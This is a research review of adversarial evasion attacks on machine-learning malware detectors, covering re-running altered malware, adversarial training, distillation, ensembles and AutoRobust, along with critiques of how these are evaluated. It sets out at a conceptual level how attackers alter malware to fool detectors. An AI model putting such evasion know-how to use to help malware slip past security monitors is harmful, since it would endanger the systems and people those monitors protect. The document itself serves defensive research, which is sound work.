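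Some malware may have no working variant that evades a given detector. *Phantomware* (2026) uses *V*(*m*) for the set of all variants of a malware sample *m* that keep its original function. If the detector labels every member of *V*(*m*) malicious, no attack can succeed, however good its search. An attack tested on feature vectors could still appear to succeed.

Installing an altered program and seeing it start is a weak check that it still works. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) showed this for Android malware. The detectors studied were static, so variation between runs didn't affect the verdicts, but the altered apps still had to work. The researchers ran original and altered apps on a phone with the same simulated user actions, then checked for crashes and whether each altered app still made the API calls seen in the original. All 100 apps from one earlier attack had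 passed basic installation checks, but only 8 of the 50 that the researchers ran kept their behaviour, as did 28 of 50 from a second attack. The researchers' own attack, which made smaller changes, kept 46 of 50 apps working.

These failures lower the success rates considerably. The second attack evaded one detector with 84% of apps. Scano and colleagues reduce this to 48% by multiplying it by the share of apps that still worked, which assumes that broken apps evade detection as often as working ones.

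### The stricter test

A stricter test alters the program, runs it again, has the detector classify the new trace, and checks that the program still works. Let *g*(*e*, *r*) be the features that program *e* produces in run *r*. A feature-space test takes one recorded run *r*₀ and asks whether

*M*(*g*(*e*, *r*₀) + δ) = benign

The stricter test uses the altered program *e*′ and asks whether

*M*(*g*(*e*′, *r*)) = benign

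for new runs *r* that the attacker has not seen. It also requires *e*′ to keep the original function, which Pierazzi and colleagues judge by a chosen set of tests.

Researchers should run the original program several times too. A detector that catches malware in one run may miss it in the next even if the program is unchanged. Without repeated runs of the original, researchers would count some of those misses as successful evasion.

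### Repeated runs against two detectors

Digregorio and colleagues applied the stricter test in *Tarallo*. They attacked two detectors from earlier research, both recurrent neural networks that read sequences of API calls. They ran each malware sample five times in a sandbox, altered it to make additional calls, and ran the altered version five more times. A run of the altered version counted as a success only if the detector labelled the new trace benign.

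The researchers first edited traces without running any programs. An attacker with full knowledge of the first detector had to add 27 calls on average, and 12 or fewer for half of the samples. When they limited the additions to 20% of the trace, 97% of the edited traces evaded detection.

When the altered programs were run again, the attack succeeded in 57% to 99% of runs, depending on how many calls the attacker could add and how many kinds of call were available. The highest rate, 99%, represents 72 of 73 runs. At five runs per program, that is only about 15 programs, which came from the group with the fewest kinds of call available.

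A fairer comparison again uses the 20% limit and allows any kind of call. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time when the attacker based the changes on one recorded run and 75% when the attacker considered several runs, compared with 97% for edited traces. Digregorio and colleagues suggest that large numbers of additions are fragile because any difference in the new run can shift them out of place.

The real gap is probably wider, because the rates for new runs appear to leave out malware for which the attacker found no suitable changes. The largest of these tests had 1,571 runs of roughly 314 programs, while the detector had caught 2,708 programs from the same collection in the earlier test.

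In another experiment, the attacker used the first detector as a surrogate and tried the altered malware on the second, which also uses call arguments. Between 47% and 63% of new runs evaded it. The researchers included only malware that this detector had flagged in all five original runs, so chance misses probably explain little of the result.

However, at the recommended false-positive rate of 0.1%, the second detector could not reliably recognise even the original malware. Digregorio and colleagues therefore chose thresholds at which it flagged between 10% and 32.5% of benign programs, far too many for practical use. These thresholds also make it flag malware more readily, so a detector with a practical threshold wouldn't necessarily stop more of the altered malware.

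To check that the malware still worked, they compared its API calls and their arguments before and after the change. If *O*₁ to *O*₅ are the sets of calls in the five original runs and *A*₁ to *A*₅ those in the altered runs, the program passed if

*O*₁ ∩ … ∩ *O*₅ ⊆ *A*₁ ∪ … ∪ *A*₅

Every call that the original made in all five runs had to appear in at least one run of the altered version. The altered malware passed this check in 89% of cases. The researchers call this a lower bound, since ordinary variation can make a working program fail. But a program could also lose part of its behaviour and still pass, because the check ignores the order of calls and anything that the original did in only some of its runs.

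Digregorio and colleagues don't report how many altered programs both evaded detection and passed this check. If the two outcomes are unrelated, the 57% and 75% above fall to about 51% and 67%.

Digregorio and colleagues describe their evaluation as preliminary, and some of its conditions favour the attacker. The attacker planned the changes in the same sandbox that later recorded the new runs, so those runs probably varied less than they would on real computers. The sandbox used Windows 7, which was already old in 2024. Both targets were academic models without the static scanner and other checks of a full antivirus product. The models also processed every call in the trace, but a defender might first remove calls that have no effect, which Digregorio and colleagues plan to study.

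### Ransomware and low-level behaviour

Adding harmless calls does little to evade a detector that doesn't monitor calls. Hirano and Kobayashi (2025), in *Evasive Ransomware Attacks Using Low-level Behavioral Adversarial Examples*, tested a detector that monitors a computer's storage and memory from a layer beneath the operating system. It uses 23 features, such as how fast the computer writes data and how random the data looks. They trained a neural network on 30-second recordings of six ransomware programs and six benign activities, including web browsing and file compression.

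Hirano and Kobayashi assume an attacker who knows which features the detector uses, can query it often enough to build a close surrogate, and has the ransomware's source code. This attacker has much more control than one who can only add calls to a finished program. But the experiment was simpler than this threat model. Hirano and Kobayashi took leaked ransomware code, made 24 variants that encrypted files in slightly different ways, and ran them on one type of computer. They did not use a surrogate to search for the best variant.

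The detector's true-positive rate ranged from 64% to 98% across the 24 variants. It was at least 90% for 13 of them and below 80% for four. Hirano and Kobayashi conclude that the changes do not reliably evade detection, though a wider search might find better ones.

The fall from 98% to 64% compares altered variants with each other, so it doesn't show how much the changes helped the ransomware evade detection relative to the original. All 24 rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 verdicts per variant, so chance may explain some of the differences. Hirano and Kobayashi tested only ransomware at this stage and give no false-positive rate, so it is hard to judge how good the detector was to begin with.

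Some features changed easily, including how fast the computer read from storage. The randomness of written data hardly changed, presumably because encrypted data looks random however the program encrypts it. This fits Saul and colleagues' argument that attackers can't easily change the harmful actions themselves. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers compared features by cosine similarity, which ignores overall size. A feature that fell to half its value throughout the recording would count as unchanged.

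Evasion of this kind may also weaken the attack, because ransomware that changes how it encrypts files may encrypt them more slowly, which gives the victim more time to react. Hirano and Kobayashi include lost speed and lost functions in their definition of the attacker's problem, but they don't report how many files each of the 24 variants encrypted.

### How often researchers run altered malware again

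Rosenberg and colleagues had come close to the stricter test in *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack*. They ran all 18,000 altered samples to check that they still worked, but calculated their success rates from edited call sequences. They report giving the detector a new trace for only one program, a ransomware sample that still encrypted files and that the detector now classified as benign.

All 18,000 samples passed the check, which required the original calls to appear in the same order and return the same values. This is surprising because malware behaviour varies so much between runs. Digregorio and colleagues point out that earlier researchers did not run the original and altered samples several times, which would have shown how much of this variation was normal.

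*The Naked Sun* (2019) also moved from editing traces to testing a working program. Its ransomware prototype, running in a virtual machine, evaded a research detector whose training data differed from the data used to design the attack. It also evaded a leading commercial behaviour-based ransomware detector. The commercial result is better evidence of a practical threat than success against an academic model, but it comes from one prototype and one product.

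Altered malware can therefore still evade detection when it is run again, sometimes in most attempts, but too few researchers have checked for us to know how often this happens across malware generally. The problem extends beyond behavioural detectors. *Security through the Eyes of AI* (2025), a review of detectors that turn program files into images, found few ways to verify that altered malware still works and called for tools that do so automatically. For behavioural detectors, such a tool would also have to run each program several times, and researchers already lack maintained tools for testing these detectors.

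## Experiments that compare defences

Developers can try to make a detector harder to evade by training it on altered malware (adversarial training), by smoothing or simplifying the model, or by combining several models. Researchers have compared these defences since about 2017, mostly by editing features rather than running altered programs. Adversarial training often does well against the attack that supplied its training examples, but it does much worse against other attacks and against attackers who target the retrained model.

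### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the network, to reduce its loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. For a malware sample, the usual loss is −ln *s*(*x*), where *s*(*x*) is the model's score. A score of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05, while a score of 0.10 gives 2.3. Adversarial training adds the loss on the worst altered version of the same program. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware*, use an objective equivalent to

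min over θ of E[ *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) + max over *x*′ ∈ *S*(*x*) of *L*(θ, *x*′, *y*) ]

Here θ is the weights, *x* a program's features, *y* its correct label and *L* the loss. E is the average over the training programs. *S*(*x*) is the set of altered versions an attacker could make from *x*, and *x*′ is one of them. The inner step (max) finds the alteration that most raises the loss, and the outer step (min) adjusts the weights to lower it. *Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples* (2018), an earlier version of the work, credits this approach to Madry and colleagues.

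In one training round, the computer takes a small batch of programs, 128 in Li and colleagues' main experiment. For each malware sample, it works out which small changes to the features would raise the loss, makes them, and repeats this up to 100 times. It then rounds the result to values the features can take, such as whole numbers of calls. Next it calculates the loss on both the original and the altered samples and adjusts the weights to reduce both. The next batch needs a new search because the updated model has different weaknesses. Each search step takes about as long as an ordinary training step, so training can take roughly a hundred times as long.

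If the model labels the worst *x*′ correctly, it also labels everything else in *S*(*x*) correctly, whichever attack produced it. But the search may not find the worst *x*′, and *S*(*x*) may leave out changes that real programs allow.

Many researchers use a version of adversarial training that needs less computation. They attack a finished model once, add the altered samples to the training data with the label "malicious", and train again. This corrects weaknesses of the old model without testing the retrained model for new ones.

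### Other defences

Defensive distillation trains two models in turn. The first learns from the usual labels, and the second learns from the first model's probabilities, such as 0.9 malware and 0.1 benign. During training, both models divide their raw outputs by a number *T*, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. If the raw outputs for malware and benign differ by 4.6, the more likely class gets a probability of 99% at *T* = 1 but only 61% at *T* = 10. This training is meant to make the second model's score change more gradually, so that small alterations have less effect. Weight decay has a similar aim and adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, because a model with small weights tends to react less sharply to its input.

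Feature squeezing simplifies the input, for example by rounding its values, and compares the model's scores before and after. A large difference suggests someone has tuned the input to fool the model. Dimensionality reduction replaces hundreds of features with a few combinations of them that capture most of the variation in the data, which gives the attacker fewer ways to change the model's input.

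An ensemble is a group of models that vote. If an attack has a 30% chance of fooling each of five models, independently of the others, it has a 16% chance of fooling at least three. But models trained on the same data tend to share weaknesses, as Rashid and Such found with moving target defences, so the real benefit is usually smaller.

### Microsoft's comparison

In *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Detection Models*, Stokes, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested distillation, weight decay and ensembles on data from Microsoft's antivirus engine. The engine first runs an unknown file in an emulator, a simulated computer with no network access. It records the API calls the program makes and the text strings it unpacks in memory.

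The researchers turned these records into yes-or-no features, such as whether the program made a certain call with a certain argument or made three particular calls in a row. They kept the 50,000 features most informative about the label, out of tens of millions of candidates. They started with 4.5 million files, but many had identical features, and removing the duplicates left 2,373,671 files, of which 43.8% were malware. The duplicates had made detection look easier than it was. The unprotected networks' error rate was between 0.4% and 0.5% on all files but about 1.2% without duplicates.

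The attacker in this study knew every weight in the model and changed up to 20 features, one at a time. Stokes and colleagues tried removing features that indicated malware, adding features that indicated benign software, and alternating between the two, along with a random version of each strategy. Strategies that removed features worked best, but they are the hardest to carry out without breaking the malware. The researchers assumed that an attacker could rewrite the malware to reach the same goal another way, and did not build any such programs.

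A majority vote of several networks was the best defence, and a vote of five was harder to fool than a vote of three. Distillation was second best. At *T* = 10, the same number of changes fooled the distilled model much less often than the unprotected one, but Stokes and colleagues judged distillation "not that effective" on behavioural data. Networks with more layers were also harder to fool, though they were no more accurate overall.

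It is unclear whether weight decay helped. The abstract lists it among the defences that reduced successful attacks, but the 2017 preprint, *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models*, reports that it did worse than no defence. The final version omits that sentence. Stronger weight decay harmed ordinary detection too much to be usable.

None of the three defences stopped the attacks. Stokes and colleagues concluded that even the ensemble only makes evasion more time-consuming for an attacker who knows the models. An ensemble of five models also takes about five times as much computing to train and run as a single model. They did not test adversarial training, so their ranking does not show how it would have compared.

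### McAfee's comparison

Huang and colleagues tested four defences for the McAfee detector, including adversarial training. The table shows the share of each kind of sample that the detector handled correctly.

| Defence | Clean files | Ordinary malware | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.964 | 0.883 | 0.304 |
| Adversarial training | 0.995 | 0.888 | 0.931 |
| Distillation | 0.428 | 0.573 | 0.577 |
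| Feature squeezing | 0.586 | 0.438 | 0.554 |
| Dimensionality reduction | 0.674 | 0.914 | 0.913 |

The test set for adversarial training contained 16,218 adversarial examples. The unprotected detector caught about 4,930 of them, and the retrained detector caught about 15,099. Detection of ordinary malware stayed at about 0.88, and results on clean files improved slightly.

Dimensionality reduction, which compressed the 491 features to 19, caught nearly as many adversarial examples but wrongly flagged almost a third of clean files. Some of its apparent resistance may therefore come from a lower threshold for flagging files. The researchers could have tested this by comparing all the defences at the same false-positive rate. A lower threshold can't explain the result for adversarial training, which also reduced false alarms.

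The distilled model did no better than chance, flagging 57.3% of ordinary malware and 57.2% of clean files. McAfee's version may have had poor settings, since Microsoft's distilled models kept their accuracy. Huang and colleagues used a temperature of 50, while Stokes and colleagues went no higher than 10. Feature squeezing also worked badly, under either interpretation of its results. The 0.438 for ordinary malware could be the share that the defence caught, but it appears in the column for true negatives, so it may instead be the share that the defence recognised as unaltered.

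The text also gives 0.998 for clean files after adversarial training, while the table gives 0.995. This difference matters little in practice, but the unprotected detector's starting rate of 0.304 is harder to explain. In the attack experiment, changing only two features had cut detection to 0.147. The defence experiment used examples from a stronger setting that allowed about ten changes, so the detection rate should have been lower, but it was about twice as high. Huang and colleagues removed duplicates and used only a subset of the examples, which might explain some of the gap, but they don't discuss it.

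The retrained model's new training data also included extra clean files and ordinary malware from the collection the researchers used for testing. They did not train a model on these additions without the adversarial examples, so some of the improvement, especially on clean files, may come from data that was newer or more similar to the test data. This is unlikely to explain most of the increase from 0.304 to 0.931.

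The more serious problem is that the adversarial examples for training and testing came from the same attack, with the same surrogate and settings. The attack tends to add the calls that most lower the surrogate's score, so many altered samples probably contain the same few additions. A model could learn to treat those additions as signs of tampering and do very well on this test without becoming much harder to evade in other ways. Huang and colleagues also made the examples before they retrained the model, and did not attack the retrained model. Their result is good evidence that adversarial training can stop a known attack, but weak evidence that it can stop a new one. They call defence against a powerful adaptive attack an open challenge.

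### Attackers who know about the defence

Distillation shows why researchers need to run adaptive attacks, designed with the defence in mind, against the defended model itself. The second model learns to match the softened probabilities while dividing its raw outputs by *T*, which pushes those outputs to about *T* times their usual size. Developers set *T* back to 1 when they deploy the model, so nearly all its scores are then extremely close to 0 or 1. Small changes to the features hardly move such a score, so an attack that uses its slope gets little indication of which changes to make.

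But the malware may still be just as close to the boundary, and an attack that doesn't rely on that slope can still move it across. Stokes and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner designed a new attack that defeated distillation on images. Researchers call this problem gradient masking, because the defence hides the information that a particular attack uses but leaves the weakness in place.

*Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2019) lists similar failures for image models. Other researchers had bypassed feature squeezing, statistical tests for unusual inputs, and a defence that replaces each input with the nearest one a generative model can produce. Rosenberg and colleagues knew of no published defence for convolutional networks that had withstood attack. They argued that adaptive attacks might be harder to carry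 out with malware, because the altered program must still work, and tested this on models that take sequences of API calls as input.

They used the same sandbox traces as in their earlier attacks, but hardware limits restricted them to 54,000 training samples. The attacker could add up to 93 calls to each window of 140, a generous allowance. The table shows the percentage of altered malware that an LSTM caught with some of the defences, and its false-positive rate on ordinary programs.

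| Defence | Surrogate attack | White-box attack | Adaptive attack | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 12.39 | 48.32 | 11.16 | 0.91 |
| Adversarial signatures | 75.38 | 75.36 | 11.65 | 0.89 |
| Ensemble, same data | 73.00 | 47.91 | 19.65 | 0.81 |
| Ensemble, different parts of the trace | 56.79 | 86.27 | 22.72 | 0.84 |
| Sequence squeezing | 48.57 | 86.96 | 38.76 | 0.99 |

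Adversarial training did worst in this table, although half of its adversarial examples came from the surrogate attack and half from the white-box attack. The contrast with McAfee's 0.931 may be because McAfee's altered samples were fixed in advance, while Rosenberg and colleagues' surrogate attack reacts to the target's verdicts. If they ran it against the retrained model, it would have adjusted to that model's new weaknesses. Adversarial training did help against random additions, reducing how often they fooled the LSTM from 23% of the time to less than 1%.

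Adversarial signatures are runs of five calls that appear in altered malware but never in benign programs. They worked well until the attacker avoided creating such runs. Sequence squeezing, the researchers' own method, merges calls with similar meanings, which reduced 314 kinds of call to 157. It then compares the model's scores on the original and simplified traces. It was the best defence against an adaptive attacker, but 61% of the altered malware still evaded detection. The real figure might be higher, since the researchers counted attacks that hadn't succeeded within ten rounds as failures.

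The paper's abstract reports that attack success fell from 99.9% to 15%, but this result is for attackers who ignore the defence. Rosenberg and colleagues argue that partial protection is still valuable because an attacker with one specific piece of malware may have to start again if the detector catches it. They consider an attacker with many programs, any of which would do, less realistic. Such an attacker would still do quite well with a 15% success rate, since with ten programs and independent chances, at least one would get through about 80% of the time.

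### A closer test of the min-max version

Rosenberg's team and the McAfee researchers both used the form of adversarial training that takes less computation, so their results don't show how well repeated search works. Li and colleagues tested the full min-max version on DREBIN, the set of static Android features that Rashid and Such also used. Li's team attacked the hardened model directly, with complete knowledge of it.

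The unprotected network correctly labelled almost none of the altered malware. After adversarial training, it correctly labelled 95% of the malware altered by the attack used in training, but only 61% of the malware altered by an attack that changes few features. The search for altered examples during training tended to change many features at once, so it may have missed evasions that need only a few changes. Adding an ensemble and a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove alterations from its input, raised the 61% to 92%. But the combined system did worse than adversarial training alone against some other attacks.

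Adversarial training also raised the false-positive rate from 0.32% to 1.78%. For a detector that checks 10,000 benign programs a day, this would mean 178 false alarms instead of 32.

Li and colleagues also found a probable case of gradient masking. When they didn't know which alterations to expect, they trained on small changes to the features without checking that a real program could make them. Against one attack, the resulting model was right 91.5% of the time when the attacker knew everything about it, but only 71.1% when the attacker used a surrogate model. An attacker who knows more should do at least as well, so the model's gradient probably pointed the attack in the wrong direction, while the surrogate's gradient was still useful.

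Li and colleagues tested their methods against an unknown attack in a 2019 competition run by MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The organisers supplied features from Windows API calls, with the names hidden, and a test set that mixed ordinary and altered malware. Competitors didn't know which samples were altered or how. The team won with ten networks trained on small changes, most of them without the autoencoder. Their macro F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false positives and gives each class equal weight, was 88.3% on ordinary samples and 63.0% on altered ones.

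The entries sorted malware into five types, such as worms and adware, so these scores aren't detection rates. Still, this is one of the few tests on behavioural data in which the defenders had no information about the attack, and the best entry lost 25 points. The test also shows how much a defender's results can depend on knowing which alterations to train for.

### Kaspersky's attempts to harden a static model

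Security vendors have rarely published tests of this kind. In *How to confuse antimalware neural networks*, Kaspersky described an attack on a network similar to one in its own products. The company also has models for sandbox logs, but this network used static features: file headers, statistics about sections of the file, and text strings. It was trained on about 300 million files. At a threshold that wrongly flagged one benign file in 100,000, it caught about 60% of malware.

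An attacker with full knowledge of the network could hide about 89% of the malware it had detected by adding content to the features. An attacker using a surrogate did about as well, and sometimes better, but needed more steps.

Kaspersky then tried three defences. Distillation left the network easy to fool. Training with random extra sections and strings didn't help, which fits McAfee's finding that random additions are a poor substitute for chosen ones. The third method scored each file several times with random parts of the network switched off, because scores for altered malware varied more than scores for unaltered malware. It could detect half of the altered samples while mistaking about 10% of unaltered ones for altered ones. The comparison seems to have used only malware, so the method's false alarm rate on benign files is hard to tell.

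Kaspersky also describes networks whose score cannot fall when someone adds content to a file, which would block this attack by design, but it reports no results for them and no test of adversarial training. It addresses the remaining weakness by combining the network with behavioural detection, rules and human analysts.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later research has mostly confirmed that a defence can look strong because the test attack was weak. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) tested eight models, seven of them with some defence, on static Android features that are either present or absent. Many attacks first find a fractional change and then round it to 0 or 1, and careless rounding can make the attack fail. A better rounding method raised the success of one existing attack on the same adversarially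 trained model from 26% to 68%.

The researchers' own attack, designed for such features, beat two adversarially trained models 99.45% and 96.62% of the time. It succeeded 94.56% of the time against PAD-SMA, a more elaborate defence that had kept the success rates of 15 earlier attacks below 17%. These results are close to a worst case because they assume that the attacker knows the model fully and can make unlimited changes to feature vectors. With fewer than ten changes, the attack beat PAD-SMA 36% of the time, and adversarial training also stopped it more often when changes were limited. Four defences that used a second model to spot altered inputs still failed more than 90% of the time with fewer than ten changes.

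Adversarial training against one kind of alteration may give no protection against another. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied a static Windows detector that adjusts to new malware each month. One attack made many small changes to the features, and the other rewrote program files while keeping them functional. Without a defence, the feature attack succeeded every time and the file attack 13% of the time. Training against the same attack cut these rates to as little as 3.2% and 5.1%. However, models trained on feature changes were no better at resisting rewritten files, and models trained on rewritten files remained fully vulnerable to feature changes.

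More adversarial training wasn't always better. Altering only the recent malware in the training data gave most of the protection against rewritten files. When Li, Akil and Bertino altered the older malware as well, the attack's success rate fell a little further, to 3.2%, but detection of ordinary malware dropped by 32% to 44% and training took 76.8 times as long.

*Q-MALDetect* (2026) found a similar limit to adversarial training in a detector that turns program files into images. The training reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 52.3% to 5.7%, but the success rate of an attack that combined several kinds of change fell only from 78.7% to 34.0%. The combined changes could move a sample further than any single change in the training data. For detectors that read behaviour logs, *A Practical Adversarial Attack against Sequence-based Deep Learning Malware Classifiers* (2025)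 found that defences, including adversarial training, generally made attacks less successful but did not stop the paper's own new attack.

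## Adversarial training on changes that real programs can make

Developers usually do adversarial training on edited feature vectors and rarely check that a real program could produce them. The model may then learn to resist changes that no attacker can make. An alternative is to work out which changes are possible and train on those. In the main published test on sandbox reports, this cut the attack success rate from more than 70% to almost zero, though only for changes that the researchers had listed in advance.

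### Training on impossible examples

Adversarial training usually finds altered examples by following the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as each feature changes. The standard method, PGD (projected gradient descent), repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest and keeps the total change within a fixed bound. This works for images, but a program's features depend on each other in ways the gradient doesn't take into account.

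Suppose a sandbox report lists every file a program touched and, separately, every file it read. Any file in the second list must also be in the first. A gradient step could add a file to the second list alone because that lowers the malware score, but no program could produce the resulting report. If developers add many such reports to the training data with the label "malicious", the model can reduce its loss just by learning that mismatched lists indicate malware. It would then resist the gradient attack very well but be no better at catching real malware, whose lists always match.

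In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) argue that gradient-based training is a poor defence for behavioural detectors. Developers can replace an example that no real program could produce with a similar one that a program could, but this takes extra computation, and the replacement often departs from the direction the gradient gave. Limiting the size of the change doesn't help much either, since sandbox reports range from ten tokens to hundreds of thousands and an attacker can keep adding entries. The researchers conclude that developers should train on all the changes a real attacker could make, and possibly only on those.

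The claim that only realistic examples help is more debatable. Unrealistic examples take far less time to make, so developers would have reason to use them if they helped at all.

### When unrealistic examples help

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this on three tasks: classifying short texts, detecting the network traffic of botnets (groups of hijacked computers), and detecting Windows malware from static features. For each task, they trained one model on unrealistic examples and another on realistic ones, then attacked both with realistic examples. The table shows the percentage of altered samples that each model labelled correctly. The text and botnet rows each show results for one of three datasets.

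| Task | No adversarial training | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Botnet traffic | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |

Training on unrealistic adversarial examples worked perfectly for botnet detection, helped a little with text and did almost nothing for malware detection. Increasing the number of examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference to the malware detector.

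To explain this, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the directions in which the attacks moved samples in feature space, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. For botnets, the similarity between the realistic and unrealistic attacks was 0.88 to 0.97, and both changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from one network port. For malware, the similarity was only 0.39. PGD changed nearly every feature by a tiny amount, while the realistic attack, AIMED, made large changes to particular groups of features. On average, AIMED moved a sample 42 times the distance to the nearest benign program, and PGD moved it 0.02 times that distance. Training on PGD's examples therefore gave the model little information about the regions that AIMED reached.

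The researchers also trained a model on examples from the MoEvA2 attack, which followed every rule they had identified about how the features depend on each other. This model caught 75.75% of the altered malware, slightly less than the model with no adversarial training. Examples can satisfy all the known rules and still be very different from what an attacker's tools produce.

The PGD result is weaker evidence than it seems. The malware detector was a random forest, which has no gradient, so Dyrmishi and colleagues computed the PGD examples on a separate neural network. The examples may have failed partly because they transferred poorly between the two models. But MoEvA2, which doesn't need gradients, failed too. The 95.24% result for realistic examples has the same weakness as McAfee's result for adversarial training, because AIMED generated both the training and the test examples.

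### Realistic examples that are too alike

Training on one realistic attack can also leave a detector vulnerable to another. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) trained static Android detectors on two realistic attacks and two unrealistic ones, and measured how much robustness the training added. A neural network trained on one realistic attack, PK-Greedy, gained 63.6% robustness against that attack but only 0.3% against the other, EvadeDroid. Training on an unrealistic attack added 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid.

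This seems to contradict Dyrmishi and colleagues, but they never tested their malware detector against a second realistic attack. A model trained against one attack may learn to recognise only the few changes that attack tends to make, as in McAfee's test. An unrealistic attack may happen to cover more of the features that matter.

Results also depended on how the detectors represented programs. A linear model trained on EvadeDroid gained 31.7% robustness against PK-Greedy with a small, dense set of features, but only 0.5% with the large, sparse DREBIN set. Bostani and colleagues suggest that a smaller feature space has fewer vulnerable regions for the training to miss.

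Training on unrealistic examples sometimes seriously harmed detection on unaltered programs. For the linear model with the smaller feature set, PGD training lowered the F1 score on these programs from 71.3% to 51.8%, while training on PK-Greedy lowered it only to 70.9%. The researchers think that impossible examples make the classes appear to overlap in parts of the feature space that real programs never occupy, and that separating the classes there reduces the model's accuracy on real programs. A neural network was flexible enough to avoid most of this loss.

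Lucas, Pai and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, found another case where unrealistic examples were useful, this time for detectors that read the raw bytes of a program file. One of their training methods changed the bytes that most influenced the model, whether or not the program would still run. This added some robustness against all three of the realistic attacks they tested. Unrealistic examples may therefore be worth trying, but developers can't assume they will help.

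### Hardening a model used in a commercial antivirus

Those malware experiments all used static features. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues worked with sandbox reports and a model that a security company uses as one component of a well-known antivirus product. They call their method AutoRobust.

The model processes a structured report directly, so nobody has to design features by hand. Its input is a summary with 13 lists. Four cover files (all files touched, and those read, written or deleted), and four cover registry keys in the same way. The other five contain the commands the program ran, the API functions whose addresses it looked up, its mutexes (named locks that coordinate access to shared resources), the services it created, and the services it started. Each entry appears only once in a list, and the lists don't preserve the order of events, so the input doesn't show how often or when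 something happened.

The researchers collected 8,600 benign and 17,600 malicious Windows programs. The benign programs came from a community-maintained software collection and dated from 2012 to 2020. The malware dated from 2017 to 2020 and belonged to three families. The researchers ran each program for 150 seconds on a virtual Windows 7 machine with no network connection. They filled the machine with documents and removed well-known signs of virtualisation to make it look like a real workstation.

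Tsingenopoulos and colleagues then let the attacker add entries to any of the 13 lists, since a program can always do something extra. The attacker may also replace entries, for example by using a different file name, in every list except the one for API functions, where a replacement might break the program. The attacker may never remove entries. They accept that someone who rewrites the source code could remove behaviour, but they assume that the attacker has only the finished program.

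Changes also have to be consistent across the report. If a program writes a file and later runs it, the file's name appears in several lists, and a new name must replace the old one in all of them. AutoRobust searches the whole report for other occurrences of the edited value after each edit, which prevents the mismatched reports that gradient-based edits can produce.

### The cycle of attack and retraining

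AutoRobust finds evasive reports with reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent improves by trial and error. The agent starts with a malicious program's report, makes one allowed change at a time, and receives a reward when the model's malware score falls. An attempt ends when the model labels the report benign or the agent reaches its limit of 1,000 or 2,000 changes. These limits are high, since an average report has about 1,000 entries.

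The agent can also use an explanation tool to find a small part of the report that gets nearly the same score from the model as the whole report. This shows the agent which entries affect the score most, but it can still change them only in ways the rules allow.

After many attempts, the researchers add the altered reports, with their correct label, to the original training data and retrain the model on the combined set. They then train a new agent from scratch against the updated model. They repeat this cycle 15 times.

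Starting with a new agent matters because an old one's changes follow patterns. It may, for example, mostly use the same few kinds of entry in every report. A retrained model can learn to recognise those patterns and catch nearly everything the old agent produces, even in reports that were not used to train either of them. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues found that agents from earlier rounds often failed against the retrained model, so a test with an old agent would have made the defence look stronger than it was.

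For the final test, they trained another agent for longer than usual and gave it reports that were new to both the agent and the model. The agent could adapt to the hardened model's responses. This makes the test much stricter than McAfee's. However, the final agent had the same design as those used in training, so a different kind of search might have found evasions that it missed.

### Nearly complete protection against the listed changes

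The table shows the results for the model that separates malware from benign programs. Accuracy is the share of unaltered programs that the model labelled correctly.

| Training | Attack success, up to 1,000 changes | Attack success, up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Gradient-based adversarial training | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

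The undefended model was highly accurate but easy to evade, often with as few as ten changes. Gradient-based training hardly helped. After AutoRobust, the new agent never evaded the model under the smaller limit on changes and almost never did under the larger one. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues say that final attack success was always zero, although they also report a figure of 1.6%. The improvement is still very large. A second model, which sorted malware into families, was almost totally vulnerable at first, but attack success fell to 0.0% and 0.5%.

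The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because the researchers don't report a false-positive rate. At 99.1% accuracy, the model mislabelled 0.9% of programs. If a third of the test programs were benign, as in the whole collection, and every mistake was a false alarm, the false-positive rate would be about 2.7%. The true rate could be far lower, but antivirus products need rates well below 1%, and the table doesn't show whether the hardened model would keep its protection at a threshold strict enough to achieve that.

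The comparison with gradient-based training also favours AutoRobust, because the final attacker made the same kinds of change that AutoRobust had trained on, while the gradient method had trained on others. The comparison is fair if attackers can make only the listed changes, as the researchers assume.

### From file names to other evidence

The explanation tool also showed how the model's evidence changed during training. At first, a disproportionate share of the entries the tool returned were files. That share fell over the 15 rounds, while registry keys and API functions became more important. Commands that the program had run also became steadily more important, which surprised the researchers.

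A specific file name is a typical spurious feature. If one malware family always uses the same name in the training data, the name predicts the label almost perfectly, but the program would do just as much damage under another name. Training only on the original data does nothing to discourage a model from relying on the name. AutoRobust trains the model on many copies of the same malware with different file names and the same label, so relying on names no longer reduces the loss.

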